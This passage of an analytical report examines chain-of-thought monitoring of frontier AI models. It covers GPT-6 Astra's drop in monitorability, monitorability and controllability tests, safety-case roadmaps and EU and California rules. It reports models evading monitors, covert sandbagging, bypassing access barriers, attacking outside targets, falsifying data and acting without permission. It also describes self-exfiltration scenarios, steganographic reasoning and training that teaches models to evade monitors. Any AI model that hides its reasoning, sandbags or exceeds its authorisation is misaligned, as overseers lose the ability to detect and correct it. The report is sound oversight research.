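Isolation is the firmest of the four because it is required, doesn't depend on reading anything the model writes, and is backed by one of the automatic stops. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This would catch Heron's request to the outside server regardless of what Heron had written about it, provided that the monitoring covers network traffic as well as the transcript.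 It would not catch sabotage that stays inside the sandbox.

Activation monitoring is the most direct substitute for reading a model's reasoning, but OpenAI seems to use it mainly to save money on screening. To use it as a fallback, OpenAI would have to show that the probes work on frontier runs, where they are not currently used. Alignment training could make monitoring less necessary, but OpenAI needs evidence that the training has worked, and some of that evidence comes from the same monitors.

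Stopping a run is the fallback OpenAI has used in practice, and the 11-day pause shows that it will accept a substantial delay. Control Room has also made stopping much faster, but the system must first detect a problem. Although every job stops if Control Room fails, jobs continue if a model's reasoning becomes uninformative, because the reviewer keeps running and finds less to report.

OpenAI could close this gap with a rule that a run must stop, or move to stricter isolation, when tests show that monitors can no longer follow the model. Its 30 November proposal for shared limits on superintelligence comes close, because it would make the ability to monitor a model the main criterion for passing the first capability threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and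 what role governments might play.

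## GPT-6 Astra: a release after monitorability fell

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed the same day that the model was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones. No rule prevented the release on these grounds. OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra because it had behaved better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but part of that evidence came from reading Astra's reasoning. Later in September, OpenAI reportedly shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had behaved worse.

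### Can a monitor find the evidence?

OpenAI uses two measurements. The first is monitorability, for which OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in December 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- *Intervention.* Researchers change something in the task and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. One test apparently adds a patient's own opinion to a medical question. If the opinion shifts the model's answers, the monitor should be able to find its influence in the reasoning.
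- *Process.* The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property.* The monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

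Most of the frontier models in the study were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It called the extra computation a "monitorability tax" and thought developers might have to accept it in high-stakes uses. It hoped to learn whether chain-of-thought monitoring could become a "load-bearing" layer of control.

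### Can a model reshape its reasoning?

The second measurement is controllability. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, which tests it by pairing ordinary benchmark questions with instructions about the chain of thought. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

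Most of the more than 13 frontier models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of such instructions in their final answers. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already written it and then used it four more times. OpenAI found that models did poorly even when researchers told them about the monitoring.

OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to hide a plan. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help, reducing controllability more than tenfold in the models the researchers followed through training. But they could not explain why the scores were so low, and they had not tested whether further training could raise them.

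### Astra's results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought that were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so only figures in the same row of this table are comparable.

| Test | Controllability |
|---|---|
| March 2026 study | From 0.1% (DeepSeek R1) to 36.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI, 10,000 characters of reasoning | GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3% |
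| OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol 23.2%, GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 93% |

Controllability rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction, and the comparison between the two models is fair. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September, is much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra, so the increase was uneven across the GPT-6 family. The 0.3% and 60.9% figures should not be read as a rise over six months, because 10,000 characters is very roughly 2,500 tokens.

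Astra also undermines one of the reasons for optimism in March, because its controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it found that controllability rose together with Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes are not responsible.

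Astra's architecture could still affect that second ability, since OpenAI ruled it out only as a cause of controllability. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) were mainly worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other developers might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't.

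On the monitorability suite, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. Most of the fall in the chain-of-thought-only score came from Astra writing less and leaving out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but it didn't close everywhere. In the patient-opinion test, the opinion still influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the opinion.

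Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only its actions and outputs. Part of this gain is real, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In one sabotage test, however, Astra scored better only because it hid its work less skilfully. OpenAI notes that Astra was trying just as hard to hide it.

### When Astra knows about the monitor

OpenAI describes its findings on evasion as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which it pushes a model to avoid detection. But monitorability also fell on the standard suite, which applies no such pressure. Another test is hard to classify as adversarial or not. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, because the model had little tendency to do so by itself. When Astra hadn't been told about the monitor, which read only the chain of thought, the monitor caught every successful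 attack. The catch rate dropped substantially when OpenAI mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to evade it.

That reaction wasn't universal. Mentioning the monitor made little difference in a test of deliberate underperformance, and GPT-6 Sol did not react this way in the planted-target test. A monitor that also saw the actions caught all the attacks by both models. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had built it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The production system sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage top priority, the level at which it pages the security team.

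Sandbagging is the bigger problem because deliberate mistakes may look like honest ones. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra could also lower its monitorability score when asked, but could not raise it. A model with this ability could keep its reasoning informative during OpenAI's monitorability tests and reveal less afterwards. This makes the tests least reliable for models that would hide their reasoning, which are the ones OpenAI most needs to identify.

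Tests of long hidden reasoning offer some reassurance. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems while working on software, choosing problems that took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always detected the hidden work. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

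This is the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, and it still seems to hold for Astra, though it now covers fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a competition maths problem a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed in minutes. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even if its true figure were half as high, Astra could do considerably more than Sol without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

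### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It argues that a model which rarely tries to do harm can be safe to release even if a monitor would sometimes miss an attempt. This is a reasonable position, but it gives monitoring a smaller role than OpenAI had hoped for in December, when the company wrote that such methods would be incredibly important if nobody could fully solve alignment.

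The best-known evidence for Astra's alignment comes from a simulation of work inside OpenAI. The company took 54,218 past Codex tasks, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn. Another model simulated the results of their tool use. OpenAI's monitor gave each turn a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, and level 4 indicates a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither model received a flag at level 4.

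Other tests point the same way:

- When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On very hard hacking problems, it never attacked a planted target outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time.
- In simulated office work without a policy on when to ask for approval, it caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8%.

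The UK AI Security Institute, however, found that Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one important setting: difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to Financial Express, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Clearer instructions about what was out of bounds sharply reduced these attacks but did not eliminate them. Astra may have attacked partly because it realised that the targets were simulated, but a model that behaves better on average can still behave worse in the setting where its hacking ability matters most.

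### Does the evidence of alignment need readable reasoning?

The Codex result depends directly on monitorability, because OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought. If Astra writes down less of what it is doing, the monitor may raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the Astra cases it would have caught with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to produce 34 flags instead of 73.

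That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Many level 3 acts are visible in the commands, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Sol also received 36% fewer level 3 flags than its predecessor, although its reasoning was much less controllable than Astra's.

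The overall drop in less severe flags is easier to doubt. Astra received fewer flags for deception and concealed uncertainty, which are hard to establish without knowing what the model was thinking, but more for searching for credentials, which is visible in its commands. This is what one would expect if some of the improvement were only apparent. But flags for moving data out of the system also fell, and that is visible in commands too, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

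The other three tests mostly avoid this problem because they measure what the model did, but Astra might behave well in them because it has recognised a test. OpenAI checks for this by reading the chain of thought. In the Codex simulation, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

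Like Google DeepMind's search for sandbagging, this check depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning about oversight "may not remain legibly verbalized" in the chain of thought.

In Apollo Research's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had little time for testing and Astra often expressed awareness of being evaluated. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed this awareness in 50.6% of samples.

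Alignment and monitoring are therefore less separate than OpenAI's two layers suggest. If Astra's reasoning had been completely unreadable, OpenAI could still have counted the barriers it ignored and the payments it made without approval. But OpenAI would have lost the labels for subtler misconduct and its main way of telling good behaviour from behaviour put on for a test. The UK institute would also have found its worrying result harder to interpret, because it knew from the chain of thought that Astra had often considered the limits of its task before breaking them.

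### Why the fall did not block the release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for monitorability. Astra's ratings, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk, depend only on its abilities. After a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's one strict rule about behaviour required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The system card mentions no equivalent rule for monitorability.

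OpenAI still included chain-of-thought monitoring in the safeguards. One of the two main cyber risks it considered was Astra itself taking a harmful, unauthorised action. To address this risk, the company wanted a high standard of alignment, backed by safeguards that could quickly detect and contain such actions. It therefore extended monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions to customers' use of the model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI was promising "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" just after finding Astra's chain of thought less informative.

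The external monitor runs alongside the agent's work and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. OpenAI admits that the monitor may miss misconduct or notice it only after harm has occurred. For some customers' requests, the system can send an alert but can't stop the conversation. OpenAI's description gives no minimum catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the monitor's performance could fall before OpenAI would consider it inadequate.

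Outsiders who want to monitor Astra have less of its reasoning to examine. The UK institute planned to use summaries of that reasoning to monitor its cyber tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated runs.

OpenAI has no current plans to let users switch off Astra's reasoning, a setting that would leave monitors with only the actions to read. It could also have required longer reasoning for risky work, since much of the lost chain-of-thought monitorability returned at greater lengths. That would have resembled the tax it described in December. But forcing Astra to write more might not bring back the missing evidence. Even at the longest lengths, its score was lower with a monitor that saw everything.

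OpenAI promised that for future models it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. This is closer to a rule than anything in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not specify the limit and can exceed it if it finds other evidence of alignment. That exception is sensible if the evidence comes from a model's internal activations, which OpenAI is investigating, but not if it comes from more behavioural tests that rely on the chain of thought to show whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

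In the system card, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems if later generations lose as much monitorability as Astra did. The critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and says that chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to serve its present function within a year. The next results were mixed. GPT-6 Sol was more controllable than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse than Astra at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Because the limit has no published value, those results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was close to it.

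### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Financial Express, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and had sometimes acted without the user's permission or used outside tools in potentially unsafe ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately reporting what it had done. OpenAI planned to do more reinforcement learning and investigate the causes before developing later models from the same underlying system.

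Jain's explanation concerned the model's conduct, not the readability of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore acted in line with its stated priorities when it released a model that was harder to monitor but mostly better behaved, and held back one that behaved worse. The second decision is good evidence that poor results on alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, even though the company has not published the standard a model must meet.

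But a bar of this kind can stop only the faults that the tests reveal. A model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra that left fewer signs of it might have passed. Some tests would still work on such a model. For example, OpenAI checks the final report on a coding task for false claims, which GPT-5.6 Sol made four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That test would do little to catch sandbagging, though.

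## What regulators and researchers would require of such reliance

Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's frontier AI law requires developers to monitor their models' reasoning. But both give legal weight to a developer's own framework, California by statute and the EU through a voluntary code. Researchers have proposed stricter tests. An October 2025 proposal covers what a developer would have to prove before resting a safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring. A November 2026 proposal covers what a developer should disclose so that outsiders can tell whether the monitoring still works.

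### Readable reasoning in the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, though this is not conclusive proof, and companies may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

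The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), mentions the chain of thought in provisions of very different strength. The weakest requires signatories to choose appropriate safeguards. Its examples include removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning, and emerging techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", but developers can choose other safeguards instead.

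If a developer does choose chain-of-thought monitoring, the monitoring must, like any safeguard, be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The examples given of such pressure are attacks by people, such as jailbreaks, but the developer must also leave a safety margin for the chance that someone or something will circumvent, deactivate or subvert a safeguard. A developer that had tested its monitor only on models with no reason to hide their reasoning would struggle to justify that margin.

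The rule on outside access is firmer. Signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both, where these are available. If a developer moved to an architecture that reasons in internal numbers instead of text, evaluators would have no chains of thought to read, and the developer would not have broken this rule. Models that are no riskier than an established safe model are exempt.

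But it would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office about the change. Under Measure 7.5 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, a developer reports anything about a model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. The AI Office can accept a full report up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith, but the developer must supply this part without delay. The report is due when the model goes on the market, so it gives little warning about a model that a company uses only internally.

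### How far the law binds developers to their frameworks

Signatories of the EU code commit to implementing the processes and measures set out in their own frameworks. They must reassess their frameworks every year, or sooner if, for example, a safeguard has become or is likely to become materially less effective. The reassessment must cover any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. The AI Office receives the framework and every update without redactions.

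Suppose a developer justifies releasing a model partly by citing evidence that its monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. The developer would have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification, and a catch rate below 85% might be one. If the rate later fell to 80%, the developer would have to repeat its risk assessment and update its report. It could proceed only if it found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it would have to add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

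This is a real fallback, but the developer sets most of its terms. The developer chooses the 85% figure, decides what risk is acceptable, and can rewrite the framework as long as it explains how and why in a changelog. The Commission can question those choices. Its enforcement powers are due to start on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

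California's Senate Bill 53 is more direct, since it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But it mostly specifies which subjects a framework must cover. For example, one line, which METR quotes in a template for developers, requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but lets the developer choose the approach.

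Both regimes therefore place a heavier burden on developers that make precise promises than on those that make vague ones. A developer that promises to monitor the reasoning of every internal coding agent takes on a duty that a rival can avoid by writing that it "may" do so. The EU code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the most important risks and describe the safeguards each tier would need. It does not require any of those safeguards to involve reading the chain of thought.

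### From the code to a company's policy

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how the code's examples could enter company policy. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, so it is not evidence that any real company has adopted the wording. The summary of the August 2025 version requires safeguards "such as training data filtering, staged model access, and chain-of-thought transparency", all three of which come from the code's list of examples. The summary of the November revision requires only "sufficient safety mitigations".

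The August template demands more in its section on sabotage, which covers models that could undermine critical work inside an AI company. The developer would keep the chain of thought monitorable and avoid training the reasoning to look aligned. Before using such a model internally, it would set up automated monitoring of the reasoning, limit the model's permissions, and have a red team attack the safety case.

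The developer would also avoid scaling up architectures that hide a model's reasoning. If competition made such an architecture necessary, the developer would be open about the risks and develop interpretability methods that make monitoring possible. Adopting the architecture is a clear trigger for these commitments. However, almost any developer could claim that competition made it necessary, and the template does not require the new methods to work before the model goes into use. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient and that the code does not prescribe them.

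### What a safety case would have to prove

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) considers what happens when a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Monitoring might then support either of two arguments. In a *control* case, a monitor reads the model's reasoning during use and stops the model from doing harm. In a *trustworthiness* case, testers check the model's reasoning for misaligned tendencies before release and find none.

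Because a clean chain of thought proves little about harms that don't require written reasoning, Schulz limits the argument to harms that do, and divides the safety case into two claims:

1. The model cannot cause the catastrophe without its chain of thought.
2. If it uses the chain of thought to work out how, the monitor will notice.

Schulz's example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers. For Heron, the software agent from the earlier examples, the developer would first have to show that Heron can't escape when it has no room to reason in writing, and then that it can't plan an escape in writing without alerting the monitor. These results wouldn't cover biological weapons, so the developer would need a similar argument for every catastrophic risk. Any route to catastrophe that involves no readable reasoning would need a different kind of safety case.

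The chain of thought doesn't have to be fully faithful, as long as Heron can't do the dangerous part of its reasoning silently.

To test the first claim, the developer repeats its usual tests of dangerous abilities without a chain of thought. If the developer blocks only the designated reasoning space, the model can reason in its answer instead, and the test overestimates what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Underestimating this ability is more dangerous because it gives false reassurance. A test may do so if it allows no filler text and the model can use filler for extra computation, or the model might fail on purpose. Since Schulz wrote, OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra have made the first claim harder to defend for the newest models.

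For the second claim, Schulz favours the method of Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help in evading a monitor. They first explained the monitoring and supplied specific strategies for hiding, then added private space for planning and automated searches for better strategies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models against the monitor, and with enough training the models evaded it completely.

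The developer must therefore decide how much help is enough for a fair test. Schulz argues that in a control case the model must fail even when given every kind of help a prompt can provide. A widely used model will eventually read about ways to encode its reasoning, perhaps in the papers that describe these experiments. A trustworthiness case can be less strict, because the monitoring has to work only during testing, when the developer controls what the model reads.

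### The missing evidence

Schulz describes the proposal as a roadmap, not a safety case or even a sketch of one. The most serious gap is that a model could pretend to be unable to hide its reasoning. Reinforcement learning might not expose this, because the model could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward. Researchers had proposed countermeasures by October 2025, but nobody had validated them empirically.

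Enough reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade a monitor, so the developer also has to show that ordinary training didn't accidentally apply comparable pressure. Schulz knows of no rigorous way to make that comparison.

A monitor must also be able to recognise encoded reasoning, which Schulz divides into three forms. In *linguistic drift*, the model develops a private dialect, which at least looks strange. In *steganography*, it hides a message in innocent text, for example in its choice of synonyms. In *alien reasoning*, it uses familiar words for unfamiliar concepts, as when a layperson reads a proof in advanced mathematics.

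One possible remedy is to have a second model paraphrase the reasoning before the first model continues, much as researchers did when they checked Claude Mythos Preview for a hidden code. But in experiments, models under enough training pressure have learned codes that survive paraphrasing. Few of the other remedies have any empirical support, and some would make models slower or less capable.

If the tests show that a model can encode its reasoning, Schulz would have the developer either abandon the safety case based on monitoring or retrain the model with less of the pressure that encourages encoding. For models whose reasoning is already unreadable, he suggests a separate translation model, which the developer could reserve for high-risk work. The unsolved problem is how to tell whether a translation is faithful or merely plausible.

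### Five conditions for monitoring to work

Schulz focuses on what a developer must prove. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose a disclosure for each to give outsiders the information they need.

| Condition | How it can fail | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work | The model reasons in internal numbers instead of text | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
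| People can read it | The text drifts from ordinary language or becomes too compressed | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation the model performed | The model invents a justification afterwards, uses the text only as room for hidden computation, or writes in code | Results from a set of tests that covers all three failures |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, colludes with the model or believes biased reasoning | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it |
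| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions | The reasoning is too poor to help, or monitoring of actions has caught up | Catch rates with actions only, reasoning only and everything |

The first condition requires two disclosures because a model can keep writing a chain of thought after it no longer needs one. Davies and Bearman would give access to raw reasoning only to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company, because rival developers could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Without this access, outsiders could not check the other four disclosures.

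Developers measure legibility with an AI grader that they have calibrated against human ratings. The grader scores how easily a person can follow the text, not whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

Each test of faithfulness checks for a different failure. Researchers can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. They can delete or alter parts of the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected. They can also reword the reasoning to check for a hidden code. Davies and Bearman want results from before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

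For detection, the developer would also explain how the monitor it tested differs from the one it uses in practice. Davies and Bearman leave out whether the monitor covers all the relevant activity, which is a serious omission. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet all five disclosures could have shown no problem that week.

The last condition can fail because monitors have become much better at judging actions. In that case, losing readable reasoning matters less, and developers can put less effort into preserving it.

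Suppose a link fails because Heron's developer adopts an architecture that does more computation before each word. Heron still writes fluent reasoning, so its legibility score stays at 3.8. Before the change, the monitor missed 10 of 100 planted sabotage attempts when it saw Heron's reasoning and actions, and 45 when it saw only actions. Now it misses 40 with the reasoning and still misses 45 without it, so the reasoning helps it catch 5 extra attempts instead of 35. In the faithfulness tests, deleting half the reasoning used to ruin Heron's work and now hardly affects it.

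The figures for faithfulness, detection and added value have all worsened. Davies and Bearman would look for the earliest broken link. Here it is the first, because Heron no longer needs to write out its reasoning. No monitor can read a plan that Heron never wrote down, but someone with only the published figures might blame the monitor and ask for a stronger one. An evaluator who knew about the new architecture would be more likely to find the cause.

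Davies and Bearman chose these disclosures from 21 candidates, which they scored on how informative, measurable, verifiable and practical each would be. They caution that scores in the middle of their scale rested on judgement. At least one developer has already reported each indicator, so the full set seems feasible.

### Good figures and ageing measures

One objection is that developers will work on the figures and neglect what they are supposed to measure. Davies and Bearman reply that they specify the information but not the test, so developers have no fixed benchmark to train for. They add that artificially improving one indicator would probably create a visible mismatch with the others.

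The second reply is more convincing. A developer that chooses its own test can pick a flattering one, and results from different tests are hard to compare, which is one of the problems Davies and Bearman want disclosure to solve. Outside access offers better protection because evaluators could run tests the developer had not prepared for.

A developer might also raise its legibility score by rewarding readable reasoning in training. Schulz warns that such training counters linguistic drift but can encourage steganography, so the score could improve while the text became less trustworthy. The rewording test might reveal steganography, unless the model had learned a code that survives rewording.

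Measures may also become outdated as models change. Davies and Bearman propose letting developers use the best method available and report every quarter or with every release. This keeps the tests current but can make trends hard to interpret. If legibility fell from 3.8 to 3.4 in the same quarter that a developer replaced its grader, outsiders could not tell whether the model or the grader caused the drop. The developer could largely avoid this problem by running both graders on the same release.

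The proposal focuses on signs of decline rather than causes such as training pressure on the reasoning. Davies and Bearman argue that outsiders can verify the signs more easily and that developers are unlikely to reveal commercially sensitive details of their training. That is realistic, but outsiders would still lack the information to settle Schulz's question about accidental pressure.

Davies and Bearman concede that a developer could report a decline and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Some other proposals they discuss would require more of developers. Greenblatt and colleagues want externally verified figures for "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. They also want each developer to publish a policy on which architectures could reduce monitorability and how it would weigh that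 loss against better performance. Shah and Dragan would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to demonstrate that monitorability has not suffered, so the developer would bear the burden of proof, as it does in a safety case.
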